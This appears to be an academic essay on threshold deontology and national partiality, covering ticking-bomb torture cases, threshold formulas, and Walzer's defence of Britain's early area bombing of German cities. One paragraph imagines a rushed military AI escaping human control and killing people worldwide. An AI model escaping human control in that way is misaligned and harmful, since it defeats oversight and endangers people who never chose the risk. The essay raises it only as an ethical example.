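# Threshold deontology, national partiality and the risk of global catastrophe

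## Constraints, partiality and three kinds of threshold

Threshold deontology is the moral view that forbids doing certain things to another person, such as killing someone innocent, even when doing them would produce a better result overall. These bans give way once enough is at stake. Philosophers usually discuss the view by imagining one person with one terrible choice. Governments face such choices too, but they act for a particular population and ordinarily put it first. Some of what governments do for their own people, such as building nuclear weapons, also carries a *global catastrophic risk*, the chance of an event that would kill a large part of humanity or, in the extreme case, all of it. Whether a state may run such a risk for its citizens' sake depends on how strong the bans are, how far a state may favour its own people, and when a risk becomes serious enough to wrong those who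 bear it.

### Constraints and permissions

A *constraint* is a moral ban on doing something to a person, even when doing it would bring about a better outcome. For example, a man who finds his neighbour's wallet with £200 in it has to give it back, even though a malaria charity would do far more good with the money. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give lying, killing the innocent and torture as their standard examples. They reserve the word "constraint" for bans that do not depend on any special relationship, so a constraint protects a foreigner as much as a friend.

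A *permission* frees a person from having to produce the best outcome. In Piers Rawling's example in *Deontology*, you do no wrong by lazing around next weekend, even though it would be admirable to spend it doing good deeds. Permissions also let people favour those they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a parent who may save their own child at the cost of not saving two children of strangers. Many people would go further and say that the parent must. That would make it a duty, but a duty to do something implies a permission to do it, and the permission is enough for asking what a state may do for its citizens.

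Consequentialists start from neither idea. In the simplest version of their theory, the right act is always the one that leads to the best state of the world. Rawling illustrates the difference with an angry mob that is about to kill many innocent people. You can calm the mob by killing one innocent person yourself. A simple consequentialist kills the one because more people survive. Rawling points out that a subtler consequentialist can refuse by treating the killing itself as a very bad event. This consequentialist then disagrees with deontologists only in stranger cases, where killing one person is the only way to stop several other people from committing killings of the same kind.

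*Absolutism* is the view that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally treated the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolutist will not kill one person to calm the mob, however many people the mob would otherwise kill.

*Threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, lies between these positions. Its defenders would refuse to kill one person to save a handful, but they think you may kill one to save thousands of innocent people, and some think you must. A constraint's *override threshold* is the amount of averted harm at which breaking it becomes permissible.

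Rawling's way of putting this in terms of reasons lends itself to a small formula. Let *G* be the good that breaking the constraint would do on balance, and let *C* be the extra strength of the reason against breaking it. Breaking the constraint is then permissible only when

*G* > *C*.

Simple consequentialists set *C* at zero, absolutists make it infinite, and threshold deontologists give it a finite value, which is large in the case of killing. The formula makes threshold deontology look like a sensible compromise, though critics object that any value of *C* is arbitrary and that the view may collapse into consequentialism. If *C* is finite and the good at stake can grow without limit, then some disaster is big enough to justify breaking the constraint. So when a government invokes the end of the world, a threshold deontologist cannot reply that the numbers never matter.

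### Why a state may put its own people first

National partiality means giving the interests of fellow nationals more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. As McMahan explains in *The Limits of National Partiality*, its defenders claim that a special relation between two people can give each a reason to favour the other, and they need not think that foreigners are worth less. Most people take the practice for granted. They do not expect Norway's government to pay pensions in Peru, for example.

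National partiality needs a defence because it sits badly with the idea that everyone counts equally. William Godwin challenged partiality in 1793 with a story that Robert Goodin (1988) retells in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* A house is on fire, and you have time to rescue either your mother or a great public benefactor. Godwin favoured the benefactor and asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'". Few readers have accepted that verdict as calmly as he did. But sixty million people with the same passport are mostly strangers to one another, so a defence of national partiality has to explain why "my country" should justify any of the favouritism that "my mother" does.

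The political philosopher David Miller answers that nationality is a valuable tie in its own right. He understands a nation as a body of people with a common identity, shared cultural values and an attachment to a territory, who want to govern themselves whether or not they yet have a state. In his view, a relationship gives its members special duties to one another if it is valuable in itself, it is not inherently unjust, and the duties are integral to it. Friendship meets the last condition because someone who never put a friend ahead of a stranger would hardly count as having friends. A criminal gang fails the second because it is inherently unjust, however loyal its members are. Miller thinks that nations meet all three conditions.

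One objection is that nations are too big to give rise to special duties. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Nils Holtug observes that we have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of our compatriots, whereas members of a small face-to-face community might really owe each other something special. This objection is strong if a group's value comes from its members knowing each other. Miller instead locates the value in a shared identity and way of life, so the dispute is over whether a tie between strangers can matter for its own sake. Goodin made a related complaint in 1988. He read Miller as then holding that institutions should respect national sentiments where people have them, and objected that this gave nobody a reason to have them.

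Miller holds that partiality toward compatriots is reasonable only when a nation balances it against duties of global justice, which include respecting human rights and dealing fairly with foreigners. He gives no fixed ratio for weighing citizens against outsiders. The duty to respect human rights divides into four narrower duties, which differ markedly in how much weight they carry against duties to compatriots.

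Goodin's own defence of partiality does not rely on nationality having any special value. He imagines a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to help, but if hundreds of people plunge in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. Beaches therefore appoint a lifeguard, whose special duty to rescue the swimmer gets all its moral force from the duty everyone already had. Goodin thinks states play the same role. We all have certain duties to people everywhere, and we discharge them better when each person has a particular state to look after them than when every government tries to look after everyone.

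Goodin prefers this "assigned responsibility" model to the more familiar view that a country is a club whose members make sacrifices for mutual benefit. Such a club would have to admit every foreign worker who contributes more than he takes out, and it would have no reason to support citizens born with disabilities so severe that they will never be net contributors. Countries don't admit all such workers, but they do support such citizens, and most of us are glad that they do. Goodin's model explains why a state remains responsible for everyone in its charge. It also explains why refugees have a claim on somebody. If a clerk forgets to put a hospital patient on any doctor's list, all the doctors together are responsible for that patient, and in the same way all states together are responsible for refugees.

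A nationalist who accepts the lifeguard model has to treat partiality as an administrative device. Goodin says that the general duties can override the special ones, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances, and he concludes that in the world as it stands it is often, perhaps ordinarily, wrong to give compatriots priority. That conclusion depends on his judgement that the present assignment of people and resources to states is bad. Someone who accepts the model could judge that assignment much less harshly.

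The two defences also have different implications for a state that endangers everyone. For Miller, the national tie has value in itself, which has to be weighed against what foreigners are owed, and the balance could be close. On Goodin's account there is less to weigh, because such a state would misunderstand its role, like a lifeguard who endangered every other swimmer to reach the one assigned to her.

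### Giving less and doing harm

The examples so far have mostly been about help, such as whom to rescue and whose pension to pay, but harm seems different. A government may build a hospital for its own citizens and none for the country next door, but it may not pay for that hospital by dumping toxic waste in its neighbour's drinking water. Philosophers who accept some national partiality commonly hold that a state may favour compatriots when it hands out benefits, but that its duty not to harm foreigners is as strong as its duty not to harm citizens. Hardly anyone in the debate defends unconstrained priority for one's own nation, which McMahan calls implausibly extreme.

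Thomas Pogge has done much to develop this position. In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) separates two claims that nationalists make. "Common nationalism" is the claim that citizens and governments may care more about the survival and flourishing of their own country and compatriots. "Lofty nationalism" is the claim that they may care more about the justice of their own state and the wrongs its members suffer. Pogge argues that both priorities have a limited scope and that neither can justify existing inequalities between countries. In later work he describes what he takes to be the common-sense ranking of duties. The duty not to harm people ranks highest, followed by duties to help, which are strongest towards next of kin and gradually weaken to their lowest point for unrelated foreigners. On this ranking, a person's nationality affects the strength of the duty to help them but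 not of the duty not to harm them.

Pogge offers that ranking on the assumption that the stakes are held fixed, so it does not settle whether it is more important to avoid harming a foreigner slightly than to benefit a citizen hugely. Its implications also depend on what counts as harming. Pogge argues that rich countries are harming the global poor and not merely failing to help them. If he is right, poverty moves from the bottom of the list to the top, but people who reject his argument can still accept the ranking.

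Goodin's evidence suggests that the duty not to harm foreigners may be stronger than the duty not to harm compatriots. If special ties simply magnified our duties, we should be especially careful not to harm compatriots, but he shows that international law often demands more care towards foreigners. A state may conscript its citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory even if this harms citizens downstream, but it may not harm foreigners downstream by damming a river that crosses the border. The same distinction applies to factory fumes. His most telling example is about nuclear accidents. American law at the time capped the liability of a civilian reactor's operator at $560 million, but if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that cap on compensation for Canadians.

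This is evidence about law, and Goodin admits that law matches our settled moral principles only roughly. Some of it also has a fairly innocent explanation, since citizens get something in return for conscription and dams, while the foreigner downstream gets nothing. Still, these rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that a government may give danger to foreigners less weight.

### The three thresholds

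The word "threshold" has several meanings here, and arguments about states and catastrophes often switch between them. A hypothetical example of a dam helps to distinguish them.

Suppose the dam stands in an upstream country and is about to burst. If it does, 50,000 people in that country's capital will drown. Engineers can plug the breach only by blasting a hillside just across the border, and the falling rock will kill twenty people in a foreign hamlet, so there is a constraint against blasting. The override threshold is the amount of harm the state must avert before it may break that constraint. An absolutist about killing says that no amount is enough. A threshold deontologist may hold that saving 50,000 lives is enough but saving forty is not. International law contains something similar. In Goodin's example, the British government may not requisition a Dutch ship to supply its troops,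 even one in British waters, "except in a case of extreme emergency".

Now suppose that heavy rain, not the dam, has flooded both countries. The upstream state owns ten rescue helicopters. It harms nobody by using them at home, and if it must choose between one stranded citizen and one stranded foreigner, most people would let it choose the citizen. Few would let it spend the day saving its citizens' furniture while a thousand foreigners drown within reach. The *limit of permitted partiality* lies somewhere between these cases. It is the point at which so much is at stake for foreigners that a state may no longer put its own people first. Philosophers have written much less about this limit than about overriding constraints, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as equally plausible that a permission to favour oneself or one's own must yield when using it would have sufficiently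 awful consequences.

In the last version, the dam is sound and the weather is fine, but the state keeps the reservoir fuller than the engineers advise because this makes electricity cheaper for its citizens. This raises the chance that the dam will burst this year and drown 20,000 foreigners downstream from almost nothing to one in a thousand. Nobody wants that to happen. Whether the state has already violated a constraint by taking this risk depends on the *risk threshold*, which is the probability above which a risky act counts as a breach of the constraint against the harm in question.

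Consequentialists have a ready method for such cases. They work out the *expected harm*, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Here that is

20,000 × 1/1,000 = 20 deaths,

exactly the number of people in the hamlet, so a simple consequentialist will regard the two acts as equally bad, other things being equal. A deontologist can deny this. Burying twenty people alive and leaving 20,000 people almost certainly unharmed do not look like the same kind of act. But deontologists then owe an account of when a risk does become a wrong, and they came to that question late. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises it with a homely example. You have promised to meet someone for lunch, and you fancy a drive to look at the scenery first, which slightly raises the chance that traffic will make you miss the lunch. If the slightest chance of breaking a promise is as bad as breaking it, you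 can't go for the drive, or do much else.

A state that crosses the override threshold may do something that was previously forbidden, whereas one that crosses the limit of permitted partiality loses a freedom it had. So enormous stakes alone don't justify letting a government do what it wants. It also matters whose interests are at stake, and whether the government would be harming someone or only helping others first.

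The questions also depend on one another. If the full reservoir is below the risk threshold, the state has broken no constraint and needs no override, although it may still be favouring its own citizens too much. If the reservoir is above the threshold, then on the common position about harm the state cannot appeal to its permission to favour compatriots, because that permission covers only benefits. It would need to show that it is averting something terrible, and providing cheap electricity does not meet that standard.

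Advanced AI makes all of this harder because either choice can lead to catastrophe. In a hypothetical race, two rival states are each trying to build an AI system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. How closely any real competition resembles this is a separate question. One government cuts its safety testing from a year to a month to finish first. Its leaders say they are averting a catastrophe, because if the rival wins, their country will lose its independence and perhaps millions of lives. Their critics say they are risking one, because a poorly tested system might escape human control and kill people everywhere, most of them in countries that never joined the race.

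A minister who replies that a government's first duty is to its own people is talking about partiality, but the critics were asking about killing. It would be better to reply that the danger is too improbable to breach any constraint, or that it does breach one but the threat from the rival is grave enough to justify it. These replies need different evidence, and the critics can accept one while rejecting the other. Better forecasts would not necessarily end the argument. Two people might agree that the hurried system has a one per cent chance of killing a billion foreigners, yet one might see an attack on those foreigners and the other a hazard of the sort that every power station imposes on its neighbours.

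## The ticking bomb: how a threshold works and where it could lie

The best-known case about overriding a constraint leaves out nationality and risk. In it, a nuclear bomb will go off in a city this afternoon. The man who planted it is in custody, and he will reveal its location only if an official tortures his brother, who had nothing to do with the plot. In many versions the official tortures the bomber himself, but that complicates the question, because many people think a bomber gives up some of his protection by threatening others. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has an innocent victim.

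The case also stipulates that the bomb exists and that torture will work. Henry Shue, one of several critics McMahan cites, titled his paper on the example *Torture in Dreamland*. A real interrogator who felt sure of all this would probably be fooling himself, so the case is a poor basis for a policy on torture. It still helps show what a threshold is, because the only things left to weigh are the brother and the number of people in the city.

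An absolutist will not torture him, no matter how many lives it would save. *Heaven*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, defends this position about torture in particular.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore came to the problem through Israel's Landau Commission, which had examined how the country's General Security Service interrogated suspected terrorists and concluded that its methods were "largely to be defended, both morally and legally". Moore examined that conclusion in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), where he declared himself a "threshold deontologist". Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) explains that, for Moore, saving two or three people is not enough to justify torture or killing, but saving a sufficiently large number is.

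Shelly Kagan's version in *Normative Ethics* has the same structure. According to *Doing Harm* (2010), a student's summary of the relevant pages, Kagan contrasts killing one innocent person to save two with killing one to save a million.

Moore puts the threshold very high. In a passage that Tyler Cook quotes in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017), he writes that almost no decision a real interrogator faces will reach it, and perhaps none will. He compares the threshold to the top of a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water rising behind the dam has no effect downstream until it spills over the top.

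The dam suggests that consequences make no difference until they reach the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the view similarly, with consequentialism taking over past the threshold. The formula *G* > *C* suggests instead that the lives in danger count from the start, but the constraint outweighs them until there are too many. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. The takeover version and the weighing version agree about when the official may torture the brother. But when 999 people are in danger, the case for torture falls just short on the weighing version, whereas on the takeover version there is no case yet.

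### Three formulas

Now suppose the official might have to torture several innocent people. Let *v* be the number of victims and *s* the number of lives saved. The simplest rule is a fixed number, which takes no account of how many victims there are:

*s* ≥ 1,000.

Another possibility is a ratio of lives saved to victims:

*s* ≥ 1,000 × *v*.

A combined function has a fixed part, which is the price of doing such a thing at all, and a part that grows with each victim:

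*s* ≥ 500 + 500 × *v*.

The numbers are invented, and they are chosen so that under all three rules, when there is a single victim, the official may go ahead only if this saves at least 1,000 people. The rules differ when there are more victims. The table shows whether the official may go ahead.

| Victims | Lives saved | Fixed number | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
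| 100 | 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 100 | 60,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100 | 100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fixed number gives a bad answer in the second row. If torturing one person to save 1,000 is a serious matter, torturing a hundred to save the same 1,000 must be harder to justify. Applied to killing, a fixed number would even let the official kill 999 people to save 1,000, provided that consequentialism fully applies once the threshold is reached. The ratio avoids this by requiring 100,000 lives for a hundred victims. The combined function requires 50,500, so it permits the act in the third row, which the ratio forbids.

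The rules also need different numbers for different wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a sliding scale, and illustrates it with the difference between stepping on a snail and stepping on a baby. Cook quotes a less alarming example from Samantha Brennan, who thinks that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing them. (Whether the number also depends on who the official is, and whose family is in the city, is a further question.)

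Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina have taken this approach furthest. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), they try to add moral constraints to the cost-benefit analysis that economists apply to law. They propose using mathematical threshold functions to determine whether an act or a legal rule may infringe a constraint. The combined formula above is a toy example of what such a function might look like.

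Christopher Wonnell doubts that functions are the right way to describe a threshold. In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* (2011), he argues that our moral judgements jump, and that following a rule should presumably not be much like running a calculation. He also gives a numerical example against ratios. We might feel that we should kill ten innocent people only if this would save 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid using an atomic bomb that would kill ten million innocent people and save the whole human race, then seven billion, because it would require saving ten billion. Wonnell concludes that no linear rule can handle both cases.

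He is right about ratios, but a combined function can produce both verdicts. If the fixed part is 5,000 and each victim adds 500, then killing ten people requires saving 10,000, and killing ten million requires saving just over five billion. The example may also be misleading, because the ten million are part of the human race and would presumably have died anyway. Many people find it easier to justify killing someone who is already doomed, whatever the ratio.

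Whoever makes this repair first decides what to think about the two cases and then picks numbers to match, and could do the same for almost any pair of verdicts. An official who is unsure about the brother therefore can't use a threshold function to decide what to do. It can still help people make their judgements consistent and notice odd ones, such as the one a fixed threshold implies about a hundred victims.

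Governments have another reason to be cautious. Wonnell argues that this kind of theory is open to political abuse because people have so much freedom to decide which actions a constraint covers and where it gives way. In the case in the table's third row, a minister could justify torturing a hundred people to save 60,000 by choosing the combined function, or refuse by choosing the ratio, and claim to be following a rule either way.

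### One more person in the building

Alexander's objections apply to any version with a definite threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a smaller bomb is in an office block with 999 people inside. The official may not torture the brother, so 999 people will die. The official then sends a courier into the building with a parcel, which puts 1,000 people in danger and makes the torture permissible. The official tortures the brother, the bomber talks, and everyone survives, including the courier.

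Alexander's own case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, has this structure: when we are one life short of the threshold, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger and then save everyone by killing an innocent person. The courier comes to no harm, so it is hard to think that sending her in wronged her badly. Yet the brother lost his protection because she was sent in with a parcel.

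Alexander's deeper complaint is about what the threshold implies for the brother. His body becomes available for the use of the people in the building when their number rises from 999 to 1,000, although nothing about him has changed. Alexander says that threshold deontologists treat such people as "expendable resources" once the number is high enough. The courier is also a sort of resource, since the official needs her only to make up the number.

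Cook thinks that a moderate deontologist can explain away such troubling results, for example by saying that dangers don't count towards the threshold if someone creates them in order to reach it. This sensible rule deals with the scheming official. But if the courier had walked in by herself, the brother's fate would still depend on her.

That may not be so bad, since close decisions often depend on small differences. A surgeon who thinks an operation is barely too dangerous may recommend it after one slightly better test result, and few people would call that reasoning absurd. The brother's case is similar on the weighing version of the view. The reasons for torturing him were already nearly as strong as the reasons against, and one more life is enough to outweigh the reasons against. It also follows that an official who gets it wrong at 999 has made a small mistake.

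This answer isn't available on the takeover version, where 999 lives have no weight against the constraint but 1,000 count in full. Alexander's case is therefore a good reason to reject the takeover version. It is a much weaker objection to the weighing version, although the brother may still reasonably ask why his protection is worth 1,000 lives and not some other number.

### Why 1,000?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the foremost difficulty for threshold deontology is explaining why the threshold for torture should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Thomas Nagel once gave fifty deaths as his example of an evil large enough to justify killing an innocent person, without explaining how he arrived at that number.

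Anthony Ellis makes the complaint at length in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. In his example, terrorists demand that you murder someone, and otherwise they will kill their hostages. Most threshold deontologists would refuse if there were one hostage and agree if there were a planeload of 400. Ellis imagines every case in between and argues that such a deontologist seems to accept four claims that cannot all be true:

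1. There is a number of hostages at which the murder stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The most popular response is to deny the first claim by appealing to vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't. Likewise, perhaps murdering one person to save one is plainly wrong and murdering one to save 400 is plainly right, with no exact threshold in between. But the deontologist Robert Nozick, whom Ellis quotes, said he had imagined a sudden transition.

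Ellis is willing to grant that the threshold is vague, but he denies that this helps. If the change happens gradually, somewhere between 50 and 60 hostages, we still need to know why it happens there and not between 7 and 20. Agreement among speakers fixes roughly where red shades into orange, but it can't settle where murder becomes right, because it must be possible to think that one's whole society is mistaken about morality. Ellis says that if everyone on earth happened to settle on fifty and nobody could give a reason, that would be "an utterly bizarre mystery".

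Ellis is equally critical of the suggestion that a wise person could judge each case without a formula, because he argues that judgement needs a basis. When a driver breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital, we can judge whether the excuse is good enough because the speed limit and the dash to the hospital both serve to protect life. But deontologists hold that murder is wrong in itself, not because of its results, so Ellis sees no common scale on which to weigh its wrongness against the deaths it would prevent.

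Cook proposes locating thresholds by a democratic appeal to people's common-sense moral intuitions. This might be a reasonable way to write a law. Ellis thinks a legislature can pick an arbitrary point within a sensible range, because the law's aim shows roughly where that range should be, and he would like to model morality on law for that reason. But as an account of why a threshold lies where it does, Cook's proposal is open to Ellis's point about agreement. It also has a problem when applied to states, because a government considering harm to foreigners for its citizens' benefit can't set the threshold neutrally by polling those citizens.

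So vagueness explains why a threshold doesn't need an exact number, but neither vagueness nor voting explains why it lies in one range rather than another. But I don't think it follows that there is no threshold.

If there were no common scale, it would be just as arbitrary to say that one hostage is too few as to say that fifty-six are. Ellis accepts this, and says he granted the two ends of the series only for the sake of argument. But most people are far more confident that a million lives outweigh one murder, and that one life does not, than they are in any theory about which moral considerations share a scale. They can reasonably keep both judgements and admit that they can't explain the cases in between. The theory then gives little guidance on those cases, where a government is most likely to want it.

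### Is it still deontology?

Saul Smilansky objects to the name "threshold deontology". In a 2003 paper that Cook quotes at length, he imagines that terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. He allows that punishing the person might be the right decision, but he calls it a "paradigm of injustice" and says that nobody can choose it as a deontologist. In his view, someone who follows constraints up to a point and consequences beyond it is a pluralist, who draws on two kinds of moral consideration and lets each sometimes override the other. He thinks that calling this outlook deontology hides how mixed ordinary morality is.

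Cook replies that the mixture heavily favours constraints. If a murder is justified only when it saves at least fifty lives, as in Nagel's example, constraints have something like fifty times the weight of consequences, and a moderate deontologist will agree with an absolutist in nearly every situation either of them meets. Constraints also come first in the theory, because how much harm would justify breaking a constraint depends on how serious the constraint is. Cook also maintains that breaking a constraint is still wrong to some degree even when it is right overall, so regret and reparations may be appropriate afterwards.

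This shows that the view is mostly deontological, but not that Smilansky is wrong to call it pluralist, since a theory can draw on two sources and give one of them fifty times the weight. Part of Cook's defence also commits him to the takeover version and its sudden jump. To keep consequences subordinate, he says that they have normative significance against a constraint only beyond its threshold, so the lives at stake don't count against the constraint until there are 1,000 of them.

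The weighing version avoids the jump, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that threshold deontology with a sliding scale may recommend exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does personally. The two theories would then differ only in their explanations. A deontologist can accept that, provided there is a good deontological explanation.

### What the official owes the brother

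Christa Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) compares a ticking bomb case with a charitable donation. Janik can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to an efficient charity. Each act saves a net 10,000 lives, and Johnson supposes that morality requires both.

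We admire Claudia if she is delighted and proud, but if Janik feels the same way, something is badly wrong with him. Johnson thinks he should hesitate, mourn, and try in some way to honour the person he killed. She uses Stephen de Wijze's term "tragic-remorse" for what he ought to feel. Ordinary remorse would imply that he should have acted differently, and regret would be too weak because he killed the bystander on purpose, unlike a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

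Philosophers call what is left over in such cases a *moral remainder*. Johnson takes it as evidence that the constraint still applies to Janik even though he is permitted to break it. She adopts Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means doing so impermissibly. Janik infringes the constraint against killing but doesn't violate it. Johnson offers this as an answer to Alexander, because someone who is owed remorse is not a resource.

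The remainder answers part of Alexander's complaint, because it gives a good reason to deny that the victim's status switches at the threshold. The official who tortures the brother owes him an apology, compensation and care, which nobody owes to a tool. But the brother could fairly reply that the official still used him, and that feeling terrible about it afterwards did little to protect him.

Johnson also argues that a deontologist should accept a threshold in the first place. Deontologists usually derive constraints from respect for persons. Johnson argues that respect also requires what she calls acknowledgment, which means taking account of everyone a choice will affect. An absolutist can mourn the 10,001 and claim to have taken account of them, but Johnson thinks the claim is insincere if no number of people in danger could change what the absolutist does. She argues that a person is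 truly part of someone's deliberation only if that person could affect its result in at least some situation.

Johnson argues that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones because doing harm is worse than allowing it. The constraint against killing therefore gives way only when we would otherwise fail to save a very large number of people. Respect thus explains both why there is a constraint and why it gives way.

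An absolutist can plausibly reply that the 10,001 people do make a difference to what absolutists do whenever there is an innocent way to help, such as evacuating the area or searching for another detonator. Taking people seriously does not obviously require being prepared to kill for them. Also, no single one of the 10,001 makes a difference alone, since Janik could presumably have killed the bystander to save the other 10,000. Only someone like Alexander's extra person at the threshold is individually decisive, and it is awkward to base an account of respect on that case.

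Johnson does better against Smilansky, though. She can show that someone can accept a threshold for deontological reasons without having to refute absolutism. If concern for the people in the city comes from the same respect that protects the brother, then the official who tortures him has not switched moral theories. Johnson admits that this doesn't establish where the threshold is. She leaves that to reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, so Ellis's question about the range is still open.

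### Gains as well as disasters

All the cases so far involve preventing deaths, but governments also justify harmful policies by what people will gain from them. On Moore's view, as Alexander reports it, averting something horrible overrides a constraint more easily than making people quite well off does. Zamir and Medina allow that a constraint may be overridden either by achieving enough good or by preventing enough bad. Wonnell notes that they also give lives priority over any amount of money.

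Suppose the brother knows nothing about any bomb, but torturing him would recover a stolen fortune from his family, enough for the government to give £1,000 to each of 50 million citizens. Hardly anyone would think this permissible, although the total is £50 billion. The smallness of each person's share could explain this verdict just as well as the view that benefits never count towards a threshold.

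The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a case that helps to separate the two explanations, that of killing one innocent person to spare a million people a headache. A headache is a harm, so the killing would avert harm, yet it still seems monstrous. Many philosophers would explain this by limited aggregation, which Liao and Lim (2024) discuss in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. On this view, whether we should satisfy the largest total of competing claims depends on how strong the individual claims are. A million trivial claims may not add up to anything that can compete with a life.

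Suppose torturing the brother would bring a very large benefit by revealing the formula for a drug that lets ten million healthy people live to 120 instead of 85. If the official may do this to save 1,000 people from dying at 50, it is hard to see why 35 more years for each of ten million people could never be enough to justify torturing him. The extra years would be worth just as much to those people if humans ordinarily lived to 120 and the drug prevented early deaths, which is a reply to the objection that nobody is entitled to live that long.

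So benefits can probably cross a threshold in principle, if each person would gain something comparable to what the victim loses. A defender of Moore could still require more such benefits than averted deaths. Small comforts and modest sums of money don't qualify, however many people get them, unless the money would pay for something like life-saving medicine, in which case the justification is the lives saved.

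Johnson sets another limit. She thinks saving a species of tree would not by itself justify even breaking someone's little finger, although it might if losing the species would harm enough people. The same reasoning applies to national prestige. A government that wanted to torture the brother for the glory of the country would have to name the people who would otherwise suffer, and explain how badly.

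## Britain's bombing of German cities: national survival as the threshold

A government at war usually justifies breaking a constraint by saying that the country's survival is at stake, and seldom by counting the lives saved. The most discussed real example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) defends the early part of that campaign and condemns the rest.

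### What Bomber Command did

In June 1940, crews in the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command still had orders to identify a target and aim at it, not to bomb indiscriminately. That November, after a German raid on Coventry, they were ordered simply to aim at the centre of a city. A directive of February 1942 made built-up areas the aiming points, "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". The declared purpose was to destroy civilian morale. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, and working-class housing became the prime target. The raids continued into 1945, when the war was virtually won and British and American bombers destroyed much of Dresden. By Walzer's figures, the British campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

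Part of the explanation is technical. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of those sent out attacked their target. Of those, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it, or about two in every nine sent out. A crew that aimed at a factory would probably miss it and hit the people who lived nearby. A British bombing offensive against Germany would therefore have to be against cities. Britain could instead have waited for better equipment, or used the bombers to support its armies, as some in the military wanted.

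Churchill also presented the raids as retaliation that Londoners demanded. But in a 1941 poll, 45 per cent of people in central London wanted reprisals, compared with about three-quarters in rural northern counties that had seen hardly any bombing, where demand was strongest. Walzer rejects reprisal and revenge as justifications anyway, and looks for a military one.

### The two conditions

Walzer takes the phrase *supreme emergency* from Churchill and applies it only when a danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Neither a terrible danger that is still years away nor an imminent but ordinary defeat qualifies.

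Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions from the fall of France in 1940 until the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and a final Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful". He imagines himself in power then, deciding whether to bet a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against that evil. He gives no odds, but says the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory appeared without it. He says he would have had to make the bet if he had looked for alternatives and found none.

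By July 1942, Churchill was saying that Britain's position had changed. When it fought alone, Britain had planned to win by bombing Germany. Since then, the Russians had badly damaged the German army and the United States had joined the war. Churchill still wanted to expand the bombing. Its defenders now argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall, but Walzer does not accept either as a reason to kill civilians. He condemns most of the campaign because most of the deaths came after the emergency had ended.

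Even the part Walzer defends is doubtful. The Soviet Union had joined the war against Germany in June 1941 and the United States in December, both before the directive of February 1942. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, adds that Britain was never truly alone, since it had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and that it had other ways to fight. Walzer could fairly reply that the danger remained, since nobody in 1941 knew whether the Soviet Union would survive, but this does not show that bombing cities would help.

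Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, requires, as a separate condition, very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will avert the danger and that nothing else will. Walzer thinks people in a desperate position have to act on weaker evidence. But the British were gambling mostly with the lives of German civilians. Primoratz is right to demand more evidence from someone who gambles with other people's lives, and the British government had little evidence of this kind.

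### Why a community might count for more than its members

The Nazis threatened most of Europe, but Walzer concludes, "not without hesitation and worry", that British leaders could have overridden the rights of innocent Germans even if the Nazis had threatened only Britain.

Walzer finds it hard to explain why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself when an individual may not. If a gunman is chasing you, you may not grab a passer-by and use her as a shield. The number of people at risk might explain the difference, but then a large nation would have more rights than a small one, and Walzer doubts that. He suggests instead that a political community has a way of life that its members inherited and will pass on to their children. He thinks we can live in a world with some murders, but that a world in which whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is "literally unbearable".

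In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer says that the community's "ongoingness" is at risk. When a Dane dies, there are still people who speak Danish, remember her and live much as she did. If someone killed all the Danes, the language, the memories and the way of life would be gone too. Walzer's view resembles Miller's claim that nationality has value in itself, but Miller uses that claim to explain what compatriots owe one another, while Walzer uses his view to justify killing foreigners.

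It is a good reason to think that exterminating a people is worse than committing the same number of scattered murders, but a weaker reason for killing anyone to keep a state independent, because a people can survive the loss of its state. The Poles did, though they had no independent state between 1795 and 1918.

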